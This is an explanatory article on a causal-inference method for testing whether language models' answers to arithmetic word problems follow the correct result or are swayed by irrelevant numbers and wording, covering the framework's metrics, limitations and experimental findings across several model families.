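# The causal framework of Stolfo, Jin and colleagues for the robustness of language models' math reasoning

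## The question the paper asks and the causal graph it draws

The causal framework for mathematical robustness is a method for testing what a language model's answers to arithmetic word problems depend on. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2023) designed it in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* because test scores don't show whether a model that answers correctly worked out the arithmetic in the story or matched the story to a pattern common in its training text. The method changes the numbers or the wording of a problem and checks whether the model's answer changes when, and only when, the correct answer does.

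Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a number) that could come next. It produces longer texts by repeating this step. Stolfo and colleagues needed only one step for most of the models they tested. They rewrote the final question of each problem as an unfinished statement, so that "how many trees will he have?" became "the number of trees that he will have is", and took the model's answer from the probabilities for the next token. These models therefore could not write out intermediate steps, which newer models routinely do.

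### Word problems and shortcuts

A math word problem is a short story with numbers that asks for the result of one or more arithmetic operations. In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) gave strong evidence that computers had not solved even the simplest ones, which children meet by fourth grade, although many researchers by then thought they had. Patel and colleagues tested three programs that turn a word problem into an equation, after deleting the question from every test problem and leaving only the story. The best program still got 77.7% of the problems right in MAWPS and 64.4% in ASDiv-A, two collections of word problems, the first of them a standard one. With the questions in place, the top scores were 88.7% and 82.2%. Much of the programs' success therefore had little to do with what the problem asked.

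Patel and colleagues also built a program that had no information about word order, and it scored 77.9% on MAWPS. They found that its answers usually depended on just one word. For example, when a story described letters delivered at "every" house, the program multiplied the two numbers. That is correct if the question asks for the total number of letters, but wrong if the story gives the total and asks for the number of houses.

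They responded by writing a harder test by hand. SVAMP (Simple Variations on Arithmetic Math word Problems) starts from 100 seed problems and applies nine kinds of alteration to them. For example, if Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives 3 to Mary, Jack is left with 5. If the question asks about Mary instead, the answer becomes 8. If Mary gives the pens to Jack, Jack ends up with 11. If the story mentions the gift before the starting numbers, the answer is still 5. The set has 1,000 problems, and the best program of the time solved 43.8% of them.

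SVAMP already contains both parts of the later idea, since some of its alterations should change the answer and others should not. But many of its problems combine several alterations, which makes it hard to trace a failure to one of them. Patel and colleagues tried to estimate the influence of each category by removing it and recalculating the accuracy. When they removed the problems that changed the reasoning in the story, accuracy fell instead of rising, largely because many of those problems closely resembled ones from the model's training. Stolfo and colleagues saw the reliance on hand-made variations as the main gap. They used stories from SVAMP, MAWPS and ASDiv-A, but generated the variations with a program and tied each one to an explicit account of what should affect the answer.

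Scores on SVAMP have since risen close to the maximum. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked 300 of its problems against the leading models of January 2025, removed 27 badly written questions and corrected three answers. The models made an average of 4.3 errors on the remaining 273 problems. About three quarters of the errors on the original version came from faults in the dataset. Accuracy this high leaves less room for crude shortcuts, but it doesn't measure which parts of a problem affect the models' answers.

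### The causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram in which points represent factors, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first factor influences the second. Stolfo and colleagues explain theirs with a problem from SVAMP in which Mark has 12 trees in the backyard and plants 13 more, and the solver has to find the total. They split the problem and its answer into six factors.

| Symbol | Factor | In the example |
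|---|---|---|
| T | Template: the text of the problem with its numbers left blank | The story of Mark's trees, with two blanks |
| N | Operands: the numbers that fill the blanks | 12 and 13 |
| O | Operations: the arithmetic that the story implies | Add the first number to the second |
| S | Surface form: everything in the wording that does not affect which operations are needed | Mark, the trees, the backyard, the phrasing |
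| G | Correct result | 25 |
| R | Prediction: the number the model gives | 25, if the model is right |

The template contains both the operations and the surface form, so arrows run from T to O and from T to S. The notation records each operation as a symbol plus the positions of the two numbers it applies to, here ("+", 1, 2). In longer problems, an operation can also take an earlier operation's result as input. Applying the operations to the operands gives the correct result, $G = f_O(N)$, so G receives arrows from O and N. The same notation would cover any template that comes with a function from numbers to a result, including a short computer program.

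On the desired route, the operations and the operands determine G, and G alone determines R. A solver on this route first extracts the operations from the story, $o = f_{\text{abstract}}(q)$, where $q$ is the whole problem, and then applies them to the numbers, $g = f_o(n)$. The names of the characters and the order of the sentences matter only for identifying the operations.

An outside observer knows much less about a language model, seeing only that text and numbers go in and a prediction comes out, $r = f_{\text{blackBox}}(t, n)$. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues therefore draw the arrows that might exist in the model alongside the ones that should. The arrow from S to R represents an effect of irrelevant wording on the prediction. The arrow from N to R represents an effect of the particular numbers apart from their role in the calculation. A model might complete 100 + 100 correctly partly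 because the number 100 is familiar, and they suggest that this effect could come from how often a number occurs in the training text. They also list a path from the operations to the prediction, for which their method gives only a rough, indirect estimate.

G, the correct result, does not appear in the text that the model receives; the experimenters calculate it. An arrow from G to R can therefore only mean that the model's prediction follows the correct result when the problem changes, by whatever internal process. A strong arrow is good evidence that the model does something equivalent to the arithmetic on the problems tested, but it does not show how the model does it.

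The desired route is also based on an account of how people solve word problems. The authors do not claim to know how humans reason about these problems, but they consider the account reasonable and intuitive, and they cite research on the independence of language and mathematical reasoning in humans. Its accuracy matters little, because an answer should depend on the correct result even if irrelevant wording sways human solvers too. A model that fails the test does not follow a correct procedure, but the experiments include no human subjects, so they do not show whether people would do better.

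### Interventions, mediators and effects

To find out which arrows are strong, the experimenters set one factor to a new value, an intervention written as do(X = x), and observe what changes. This is more informative than studying a model's mistakes on an existing test, where the problems with large numbers might also have long stories, so it would be unclear which caused the mistakes. If the experimenters change only the numbers, a difference in the answers cannot be due to the story.

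Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, had already used interventions of this kind to study gender bias. In one example, changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" raised the probability of "he" as the next word from about 3.1% to 31.5%, while the probability of "she" fell from 22.4% to 2.4%. They also point out that an experimenter can run the same model on both versions of a sentence and compare the results, whereas a doctor cannot observe how the same patient would have responded to a different drug.

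A mediator is a factor on the path between a cause and an outcome. The standard example comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001). A drug acts on a disease but also gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may also affect the disease, so aspirin is the mediator. The total effect of the drug is its influence on the disease through all paths, including the one through aspirin. The direct effect is its influence on the disease while aspirin intake stays fixed.

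Pearl's other example, discrimination in hiring, is closer to the case of word problems. The court wants to know whether the employer would have decided differently about an applicant of the other sex with everything else the same. An applicant's sex might also affect the decision through qualifications, but the lawsuit is not about that effect. In a word problem, the correct result plays the role of the qualifications, so a model's prediction should change only if the correct result changes.

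An experimenter cannot set G independently, because the operations and the operands determine it completely, but can choose changes that leave it the same. If Mark starts with 20 trees and plants 11, the correct result moves from 25 to 31, and the model's response reflects both the desired route through G and any direct influence of the numbers. This response is the total effect of the operands. If Mark starts with 10 trees and plants 15, the correct result is still 25, so any change in the prediction must come along the unwanted arrow from N to R, and this change is the direct effect.

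The same is true of wording. Replacing Mark's trees with a library that owns 12 atlases and buys 13 more changes the surface form but keeps the addition, while replacing them with a story that calls for multiplication also changes the correct result.

Stolfo and colleagues call a model sensitive if its prediction changes when the correct result changes, which shows up as a high total effect. They call it robust if its prediction stays the same when the correct result does, which shows up as a low direct effect. A good solver needs both, because a program that printed 25 for every problem would be perfectly robust but not sensitive, and one that guessed at random would change its answers whether or not the correct result changed.

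Vig and colleagues' forerunner to this work used components inside the model, such as individual neurons, as mediators, which required access to the model's internals. In the graph for word problems, the mediator is a property of the problem, so the test needs only the model's output probabilities. The researchers could therefore include GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through an online interface, though they had to make some approximations because OpenAI limited the probabilities it released.

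### Authors and publication history

Alessandro Stolfo and Zhijing Jin contributed equally to the paper. Stolfo, Kumar Shridhar and Mrinmaya Sachan were at ETH Zürich; Jin and Bernhard Schölkopf were at both ETH and the Max Planck Institute in Germany. The five first presented the framework in 2022, at a workshop on mathematical reasoning at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Their workshop paper, *A Causal Framework to Quantify Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning with Language Models*, covered only problems with two operands. The full paper added three-operand problems and more models, and followed in July 2023 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Toronto. It is also chapter 5 of Jin's doctoral thesis at the University of Tübingen.

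Jin's thesis, *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2024), distinguishes between interpreting a model by inspecting and altering its internal states and interpreting it by changing the input and recording what happens to the output. Jin calls the second method "behavioral interpretability" and gives the word-problem study as the example. A biography from Jin's 2022 fellowship, on the Future of Life Institute's *Zhijing Jin* page, places her use of causal inference to make language models more robust and explainable under "inner alignment". In AI safety, the term usually means that a trained system pursues the goal its developers trained it for, not another goal that produced the same behavior during training. A model that gets the right answers by the wrong route loosely resembles a failure of inner alignment. But the biography describes a whole research program and mentions no particular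 paper, and the 2023 paper makes no claims about the goals of AI systems. In its ethics statement, Stolfo, Jin and colleagues state the more modest aim of putting checks on existing models and helping people understand them before use.

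## How the effects are defined and measured

Stolfo and colleagues calculate every effect from pairs of problems in which the second is a changed version of the first. Let $P$ be the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers when given the first problem, $P'$ the probabilities when given the second, and $\delta(P, P')$ a measure of the difference between them. An effect is the average of $\delta$ over many pairs. The four effects differ only in how the experimenters choose the second problem.

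### The four effects

For the total causal effect (TCE) of the operands, the template stays the same and the experimenters draw new numbers at random:

$$\text{TCE}(N \text{ on } R) = \sum_{n'} \mathbb{P}(n')\,\delta(P, P'), \quad P' = \mathbb{P}(R \mid T, do(N = n'))$$

The sum is an average over all possible new operands $n'$, each weighted by its probability of being drawn. In the paper's example, Ruby shares 87 candies among 29 friends, so each friend gets 3. In the second version, she shares 35 candies among 5 friends, so each gets 7.

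The direct causal effect (DCE) of the operands has the same $P'$ but a smaller pool of numbers:

$$\text{DCE}(N \to R) = \sum_{n'} \mathbb{P}(n' \mid G)\,\delta(P, P')$$

The condition "$\mid G$" limits the draw to numbers that give the original result. For example, 13 school buildings with 10 classrooms each and 65 buildings with 2 each both give 130 classrooms.

To measure the effects of the text, the experimenters keep the numbers and replace the template:

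$$\text{TCE}(T \text{ on } R) = \sum_{t'} \mathbb{P}(t')\,\delta(P, P'), \quad P' = \mathbb{P}(R \mid N, do(T = t'))$$

Sean has 23 whistles, which is 6 more than Charles has, so Charles has 17. In the replacement story, Jovana has 23 pounds of shells and adds 6 more, so the same numbers give 29.

For the direct effect of the surface form, the new template must call for the same operations as the old one:

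$$\text{DCE}(S \to R) = \sum_{t'} \mathbb{P}(t' \mid O)\,\delta(P, P')$$

A shop that orders 6 cases of 17 t-shirts gets 102 t-shirts. If a roller coaster costs 6 tickets per ride, 17 friends need 102 tickets.

The two formulas for total effects also allow draws that leave the result unchanged, but the experiments exclude them. In the 2022 workshop version, Stolfo and colleagues require the correct result to differ in every pair for a total effect and to match in every pair for a direct effect. They also require that when the numbers change, both must change.

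None of the four quantities isolates the effect of the operations. Replacing the problem about Sean's whistles with the one about Jovana's shells turns a subtraction into an addition, but also changes the people, objects and sentences. TCE(T on R) therefore combines the effects of the operations and the surface form, while DCE(S → R) measures only the effect of the surface form. Stolfo and colleagues compare the two to roughly estimate the operations' effect. If a model changed its answer in 90% of pairs whose stories require different operations, but in 20% of pairs whose stories require the same one, the operations would clearly matter.

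The difference of 70 points would not be the exact size of their effect. As *Causal mediation analysis with double machine learning* (2020) explains, subtracting a direct effect from a total effect is guaranteed to give the indirect effect only if the cause and the mediator do not interact. If a model changes its answer with every new story, its total and direct effects are both 1 and the difference is 0, even if the operations help determine which answer it gives. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that, ideally, people would make the smallest possible edit to each template. In Sean's story, for example, replacing "more" with "fewer" would turn the subtraction into an addition without changing anything else.

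### Two measures of change

The change in prediction looks only at the model's top answer, $r$ before the change and $r'$ after it:

$$\delta_{\text{cp}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r \neq r' \\ 0 & \text{if } r = r' \end{cases}$$

The measure's average is the share of pairs in which the answer changed. A change from 25 to 26 counts as much as a change from 25 to 200. Stolfo and colleagues chose to count all changes equally because language models are poor at representing numbers on a continuous scale. The measure also does not depend on whether either answer is right.

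The relative change in confidence does take the correct results into account. With $g$ for the original result and $g'$ for the new one, it averages two ratios:

$$\delta_{\text{rcc}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P(g) - P'(g)}{P'(g)} + \frac{P'(g') - P(g')}{P(g')}\right)$$

Suppose Mark's 12 and 13 trees become 20 and 11, so the correct result changes from 25 to 31. Suppose the model's probability for 25 then falls from 0.30 to 0.10, and its probability for 31 rises from 0.05 to 0.20. The first ratio is (0.30 − 0.10)/0.10 = 2, the second is (0.20 − 0.05)/0.05 = 3, and the relative change in confidence is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5.

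The idea came from a study of grammar by Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues (2021), *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. They changed the subject of a sentence from "author" to "authors" and measured the relative change in how strongly a model preferred one verb form over the other.

Because the measure divides by probabilities, very small ones can inflate it. If the probability for 25 had fallen to 0.0001 instead of 0.10, the drop would have been about 0.30 instead of 0.20, but the first ratio would be 2,999 and the measure would jump from 2.5 to 1,501. A few such pairs can dominate an average. The score can also be high when the model answers badly. A correct result whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand contributes a ratio of 999, though the model would still almost never choose it.

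The measure is also asymmetric, because neither ratio can fall below −1 but both can rise without limit. If a model's confidence doubled in half the cases and halved in the rest, for reasons unrelated to the problem, the ratios would be 1 and −0.5, averaging 0.25. A positive total effect is therefore not enough to show sensitivity.

When the correct result stays the same, $g$ and $g'$ are the same number, and the formula simplifies to

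$$\delta_{\text{rcc}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P(g)}{P'(g)} + \frac{P'(g)}{P(g)}\right) - 1$$

This is zero if the model's confidence stays the same and positive if it rises or falls. A fall from 0.30 to 0.10 gives about 0.67. Random doubling and halving gives 0.25, as it did for the total effect, so noise of this kind raises both effects equally. In the workshop paper, Stolfo and colleagues used the larger of the two ratios for these pairs instead of the average. The same fall would have scored 2, so the direct effects on confidence in the two papers are not comparable.

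### Why the gap matters

The table shows what some simple solvers would score on the change in prediction. The scores for changes of numbers are for addition problems.

| Solver | New numbers: TCE | New numbers: DCE | New story: TCE | New story: DCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is always right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always answers 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks a number from 1 to 300 at random each time | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
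| Repeats the first number in the story | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds the numbers, whatever the story | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is always one too high | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The program that always answers 25 and the random guesser have no gap between their total and direct effects, while the perfect solver has the largest possible gap. The program that always adds looks perfect until the story changes, so the method needs both kinds of intervention. The consistently wrong solver in the last row also has the largest possible gap, so the change in prediction has to be read alongside accuracy or the relative change in confidence.

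Some real models are robust without being sensitive. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, applied the method to deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For instance, "I do not have any brown sugar" follows from "I do not have any sugar", but "I have brown sugar" does not follow from "I have sugar". They changed either the two terms, here "sugar" and "brown sugar", or the sentence around them. One version of RoBERTa got 94% of the problems in a standard collection right. When the surrounding sentence changed, it was among the most robust of the eight models they compared and also among the least sensitive. It changed its answer about as often when it should have as when it should not have, because words such as "not" tended to have little effect on its answers.

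Rozanova and colleagues also tested a copy of this model trained further on a small set of logic problems. For changes to the two terms, the total effect rose from 0.61 to 0.75 and the direct effect fell from 0.34 to 0.28, so the gap between them grew from 0.27 to 0.48. Accuracy on the standard collection dropped to 67%, so the gap and the benchmark score can evidently move in opposite directions.

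The gap alone doesn't show how large the two effects are. A model with effects of 0.95 and 0.85 has the same gap as one with effects of 0.15 and 0.05, but the first changes its answer almost every time and the second hardly ever does.

### Problems, prompts and sampling

Stolfo and colleagues turned questions from ASDiv-A, MAWPS and SVAMP into unfinished statements. They kept only the questions that began with "How many", used a language-processing program to find the subject, object and verbs, and checked some of the rewritten problems by hand. This left 437 templates with two operands and 307 with three.

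All operands and results were whole numbers from 1 to 300. This limit reduced the computation needed and ensured that most of the models treated each number as a single token. The researchers took only the probabilities of these 300 numbers and rescaled them to add up to 1. This assigns a model an answer even if it would hardly ever have continued the sentence with a number. If the 300 numbers together had a probability of 1%, rescaling would multiply each number's probability by 100.

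A model that reasons in writing before it answers needs a different procedure, since its answer depends on the text it has just produced. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used one such procedure in *Walk the Talk* to test whether models' explanations match what influences their answers. They collected 50 responses with written reasoning to each question and compared how often each answer appeared before and after changing the question.

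For each template and each kind of intervention, Stolfo and colleagues generated 500 pairs of problems, or 218,500 pairs for the two-operand templates. They averaged the results over three random draws. For GPT-3, GPT-NeoX and LLaMA, they used only 20 pairs per template, or 8,740, because of limited budget and computing power. They measured only the change in prediction for LLaMA, because it splits numbers into separate digits, which makes the probabilities of longer numbers hard to compare.

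For GPT-3, OpenAI's interface normally showed the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens. The company raised this limit to 100 for the main experiments, but a correct result could still be missing from the list. For total effects, if the original result was on the list before the change but not after it, the researchers used the probability of the hundredth token as the result's probability after the change. This understates the change, because the true probability could only be lower. If the original result was missing before the change, they counted its ratio as zero. They treated the new result the same way, with before and after reversed. For direct effects, they dropped any pair in which the correct result was missing from either list.

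They report that the correct result was missing in fewer than 10% of cases and call the estimates reasonable. But the dropped pairs are not a random sample. They include pairs in which the model's confidence in the right answer fell sharply after a harmless change, so leaving them out makes GPT-3 look more robust on the relative change in confidence. This affects the change in prediction much less, because that measure needs only the top answer.

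### Limitations and objections

Stolfo and colleagues list four limitations. The models might have seen the problems in training, the problems cover a narrow range of numbers and forms, OpenAI's restrictions reduced the number of pairs and the precision of the estimates, and all the problems are in English. They also note that it is impossible to test every surface form, so the direct effect of S covers only the stories in their collection. The design is open to several other objections that they don't list.

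The experimenters can hold the correct result fixed only by choosing matched problems with the same result. In Pearl's example, by contrast, a doctor could set the patients' aspirin dose separately from the drug.

Matching the result greatly narrows the choice of numbers. If the original problem is 12 + 13, 23 other ordered pairs have the same sum, but more than 44,000 pairs are eligible for the total effect. For 13 × 10 there are seven alternatives, one of which describes a school with a single building and 130 classrooms. The total and direct effects are therefore measured on different ranges of numbers, which may explain some of the gap between them.

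A direct effect of the operands could come from differences in difficulty as well as from familiarity with certain numbers. Multiplying 13 by 10 only takes an extra zero, while 65 × 2 takes some calculation. If a model answered 130 to the first and 120 to the second, its mistake on the harder problem would add to the direct effect.

In *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues (2024) tested whether models, like children, have more trouble with sums that involve carrying a digit. They found no such effect in models including LLaMA 2 and GPT-4 Turbo, so carrying is an unlikely explanation for those models. Other kinds of difficulty could still matter, and the result is only weak evidence about the older models in the 2023 paper.

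The direct effect of the surface form raises a similar problem. The experimenters replace the whole story, so a high DCE(S → R) shows that something in the wording matters but doesn't identify what. Replacing the story is also a much larger change than rewording a sentence or adding a distracting one, and a model could cope well with one of these changes and badly with another. Opedal and colleagues varied one feature at a time and found that almost all of their models did better when Alice gave apples away than when the problem compared her apples with Bob's, though both problems required the same subtraction. The models also did worse when the wording suggested the wrong operation, as in Sean's story, where "more" leads to a subtraction.

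Smaller edits would help find the cause. Matton and colleagues had a second language model change one idea in a question, such as a person's gender, and leave the rest unchanged. But the second model sometimes makes errors, and the method can fail when two ideas in a question are closely linked.

It is also unclear how much the measures add to plain accuracy. Stolfo and colleagues compared the relative change in confidence with how often the correct result was among a model's ten most likely answers. Across templates, accuracy correlated positively with the total effects (0.24 for the numbers and 0.49 for the text) and negatively with the direct effects (−0.26 and −0.36). They take this as support for the framework. The correlations are modest, which also suggests that the measures capture something accuracy does not.

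The change in prediction adds little information about very accurate models. If a model answers 95% of the original problems and 95% of the changed ones correctly, at most 10% of the pairs can contain an error. Its direct effect is then at most 0.10 and its total effect at least 0.90, however it solves the problems. The measure is more informative about weaker models, whose mistakes may be consistent or erratic.

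A model may have seen the templates in training, since they come from public collections. Using new numbers gives some protection, because a model that recited a memorized answer would not change it when the numbers changed, and so would have a low total effect. As a further check, Stolfo and colleagues removed the question from the templates, as Patel and colleagues had done. The total and direct effects became about equal, as they would for random guessing, and the researchers conclude that memorized patterns in the templates did not affect their measurements. The check shows that the story alone could not produce the gap between the two effects, but it can't rule out that a model did better on complete problems because it had seen the same wording, question included, with other numbers. Opedal and colleagues avoided this difficulty by generating new problems for their tests.

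## What the experiments found across model sizes and instruction tuning

Most of the models that Stolfo and colleagues tested changed their top answer almost as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed. The largest versions of GPT-3 did far better, at least on problems with two numbers. These versions had all undergone instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from their size.

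The main experiments tested thirteen models. A separate set tested three versions of Meta's LLaMA, along with Alpaca, a model derived from LLaMA. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Group | Models | Parameters | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, from OpenAI | Distilled, Small, Medium, Large, XL | About 80 million to 1.5 billion | No |
| Models from EleutherAI, a research group | GPT-Neo 1.3B, GPT-Neo 2.7B, GPT-J-6B, GPT-NeoX-20B | 1.3 to 20 billion | No |
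| GPT-3, from OpenAI | Curie | Fewer than 175 billion | Yes |
| GPT-3, from OpenAI | Instruct, Davinci-002, Davinci-003 | 175 billion | Yes |
| LLaMA, from Meta (separate runs) | 7B, 13B, 30B | 7 to 30 billion | No |
| Alpaca, from Stanford (separate run) | Alpaca | 7 billion | Yes |

### Changing the numbers

The distilled and small versions of GPT-2 reacted little to new numbers, whether or not these changed the correct answer, so they were fairly robust but not sensitive. Stolfo and colleagues also took pairs of numbers from 0 to 50 and recorded the probability that a model gave to their correct sum, averaged over 20 templates. Distilled GPT-2 apparently just favored round numbers, which may explain the weak reactions. It gave low probabilities throughout, but higher ones when the correct sum was 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50, whichever two numbers produced it.

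The models from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-Neo reacted more strongly, but about equally whether or not the correct result changed.

For GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the two measures give different results. The total effect on confidence was about 30 times the direct effect in GPT-J and about 1,000 times in GPT-NeoX. But both models' top answers changed almost as often when they should have stayed the same as when they should have changed, with a gap of only 5.2 percentage points for GPT-NeoX. A correct result could become much more likely without becoming the top answer, and GPT-J's answers were nearly always wrong. In the workshop paper, Stolfo and colleagues plotted the accuracy of GPT-J and nine other models on a scale that ends at 2%; only Davinci needed a larger scale. The shift in confidence suggests that GPT-J had learned something about the arithmetic, but not enough to determine its answers.

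GPT-J's figure of 30 also depends on the formula. It was 12 in the workshop paper, which scored a harmless change (one that leaves the correct result the same) by the larger of the two ratios instead of their average. If the probability of the correct result rises or falls by a factor of $k$, the larger ratio is $k - 1$ and the average is $(k-1)^2/2k$, which is always less than half as large. The new formula alone would therefore raise the figure from 12 to more than 24, so most of the increase comes from the change of formula.

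Davinci-003 behaved very differently. Its top answer changed in 17% of the pairs where the correct result stayed the same. The total effect exceeded the direct effect by 84 percentage points, so its answer must have changed almost every time the correct result did.

Even so, the Davinci models had the highest direct effect on confidence. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that these models kept giving the same answer while its probability varied a lot. For example, the correct result can easily remain the top answer when its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3.

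A minority of very large drops could also explain the high average. Suppose a model's top answer changes in 17% of pairs, and in each of them the probability of the correct result falls from 0.9 to 0.009. Each of these pairs scores about 49, which puts the average for all pairs at about 8 even if nothing changes in the other 83%. A weak model whose probability for the correct result varies between 0.002 and 0.004 scores only 0.25, so a model that is usually right and confident can look less robust on this measure than one that is always unsure.

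The addition chart fits this account. GPT-J and Davinci-002 gave the correct sum a higher probability than distilled GPT-2 did, but the probability varied more between pairs of numbers with the same sum, especially in GPT-J. The chart may exaggerate the variation in Davinci-002, because the researchers recorded the probability as zero whenever the correct sum was not among the model's five most likely tokens.

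### Changing the story

New stories produced a similar pattern, with a gap of 76 percentage points for Davinci-003. In the workshop paper, Stolfo and colleagues also found that in every model smaller than GPT-J, the total effect of the text on confidence was no larger than the direct effect. Replacing an addition story with a multiplication story changed these models' confidence no more than replacing it with another addition story.

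In all the models without instruction tuning, harmless changes to a problem's numbers had a larger direct effect than harmless changes to its story. In Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, however, changes to the story had at least as large an effect as changes to the numbers. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that large instruction-tuned models tend to be more susceptible to the wording of a problem, while smaller models tend to be more susceptible to its numbers.

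The difference is modest in Davinci-003. A total effect cannot exceed 1, so a gap of 0.76 means the direct effect of the story was at most 0.24, compared with 0.17 for the numbers.

The pattern in the weak models could come from copying, since a model that repeats a number from the problem changes its answer only when the numbers change. In an accurate model, the direct effects come from mistakes, so their sizes depend on whether the mistakes cluster in certain stories or around certain numbers. Suppose a model solves 90% of the stories with any numbers and the other 10% with none, and never gives the same wrong answer twice. Changing only the numbers then changes the answer in 10% of pairs. Changing the story changes the answer in 19%, because the model solves both stories in only 81% of pairs. The results for the Davinci models are therefore what one would expect if some stories were harder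 for them than others, and don't necessarily show that an irrelevant name or object misled them.

### Size or training

The LLaMA experiments were meant to separate the effect of size from that of instruction tuning. They measured how often the top answer changed when the numbers did. The gap between total and direct effects grew from the 7B model to the 13B and 30B models. Accuracy also rose, from 11.1% to 25.7% and 32.8%, according to Jin's thesis.

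Size predicts the gap less well across model families than within them. GPT-NeoX has almost three times as many parameters as LLaMA 7B, but its gap was 5.2 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for LLaMA. The comparison is not exact, because the experiments used a different procedure to read LLaMA's answers.

The only comparison of the same model before and after instruction tuning is between LLaMA 7B and Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made by training LLaMA 7B on instructions for everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca changed its answers less often than LLaMA 7B both when it should have and when it should not have, so it was more robust but less sensitive. The gap rose only from 9.0 to 9.5 points, and accuracy from 11.1% to 13.0%. Stolfo and colleagues call the difference in the gap minimal, and given the reduced number of pairs, it could be due to chance.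 They suggest that instructions focused on reasoning, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, might help more.

Results for Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model with instruction tuning, also suggest that tuning is not enough. In the workshop paper, Curie's top answers changed about as often in both kinds of pair. The total effect on its confidence was 3.5 times the direct effect, well below the ratio of 12 that the researchers then reported for GPT-J, which had no instruction tuning.

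Size alone does not explain performance either, because Instruct, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 performed differently even though all three have 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained Davinci-002 on answers that human reviewers had rated highly. It trained Davinci-003 by reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Davinci-002 did much better than the smaller models without reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning cannot be the whole explanation.

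Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 also belong to a later series, GPT-3.5, and may have had more or different pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text). Stolfo and colleagues name the choice of instructions, reinforcement learning and additional pre-training as possible causes. They could not determine which was responsible because OpenAI had not published the training details.

A test of the original GPT-3, without instruction tuning, would have narrowed this down. OpenAI offered that model, and Jin's thesis includes its results on a different task, a set of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. It answered 47% correctly, slightly below the 49% expected from guessing. An early instruction-tuned version scored 57%, Davinci-002 56% and Davinci-003 63%. LLaMA and Alpaca both scored about 45%. On those questions, instruction tuning seems to have helped GPT-3 a great deal and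 LLaMA hardly at all. The result may not carry over to word problems, because part of the gain could come from learning to answer a question directly, and the word problems only required the model to finish a sentence.

Stolfo and colleagues became more cautious about size between the two versions of their paper. The workshop version covered eleven models, none with between 6 and 175 billion parameters. The Davinci model had a gap of 63 percentage points for numbers and 57 for stories, while the other models had almost none. They took this as support for the hypothesis of emergent abilities, which are skills that appear in large models but can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones, which lack them. They added that models of intermediate size would provide stronger evidence.

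The final version includes some of these models. GPT-NeoX showed no jump, and the LLaMA models improved step by step. Stolfo and colleagues now present emergence as one possible explanation, alongside the changes in training. In the published abstract, they write only that robustness does not seem to improve continuously with size and that the Davinci models are dramatically better than the other GPT models. They still had no results for models between 30 and 175 billion parameters.

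### Problems with three numbers

The researchers tested only the three largest GPT-3 models on three-number problems, since no other models had done well on two-number problems. For example, in a problem where Mark has 12 trees, plants 13 more and then cuts down 5, a model has to combine an addition and a subtraction before it produces its first token.

On the longer problems, the direct effect of the numbers on Davinci-003's top answer rose from 0.17 to 0.87, so it gave a different answer in 87% of the pairs with the same correct result. The gap between total and direct effects shrank sharply on both measures. Stolfo and colleagues describe this as unstable behavior even in the models that did well on simpler problems. But the models also got most of the longer problems wrong, with accuracies of 2% for Instruct, 11% for Davinci-002 and 15% for Davinci-003, according to Jin's thesis.

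### How much accuracy explains

A simple calculation shows what direct effect to expect from errors alone. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability $a$, independently on each version of a problem, and its wrong answers never coincide. When the correct result stays the same, the model repeats its answer only if it is right both times, so

$$\text{DCE} = 1 - a^2$$

Under the formula, a direct effect of 0.17 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%, and one of 0.87 to about 36%. Davinci-003's accuracy on the longer problems was 15%, and the formula predicts a direct effect of 0.98 at that accuracy. The model gave matching answers in 13% of pairs, whereas the formula predicts about 2%.

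Either Davinci-003 sometimes repeated the same wrong answer, or its correct answers were concentrated in certain templates. If it had solved 15% of the templates every time and the rest never, its direct effect would have been 0.85, close to the measured value. The direct effect therefore reflects some aspects of consistency that accuracy does not, and here it indicates that Davinci-003 was more consistent than one would expect from a model that was wrong so often.

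If matches that involve a wrong answer are equally common in both kinds of pair, the gap is the share of same-result pairs in which the model is right both times, so it cannot exceed the model's accuracy. The gap was 9.0 points for LLaMA 7B, whose accuracy was 11.1%, and 9.5 points for Alpaca, whose accuracy was 13.0%. If success on one problem in a pair were independent of success on the other, the gaps would have been only 1.2 and 1.7 points. On this reading, both models solved a small set of problems fairly reliably and failed at nearly all the others.

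Steady progress in accuracy could also explain the apparent jump in the gap from the smaller models to Davinci. If successes are independent, the gap is $a^2$, so an increase in accuracy from 10% to 30% raises it by 8 percentage points, while an increase from 70% to 90% raises it by 32.

The modest correlations between accuracy and the four effects do not test this interpretation, because they concern the relative change in confidence rather than the top answer. Accuracy statistically accounts for between 6% and 24% of the variation between templates (the squared correlations). Some of the remaining variation may come from the extreme ratios that small probabilities produce.

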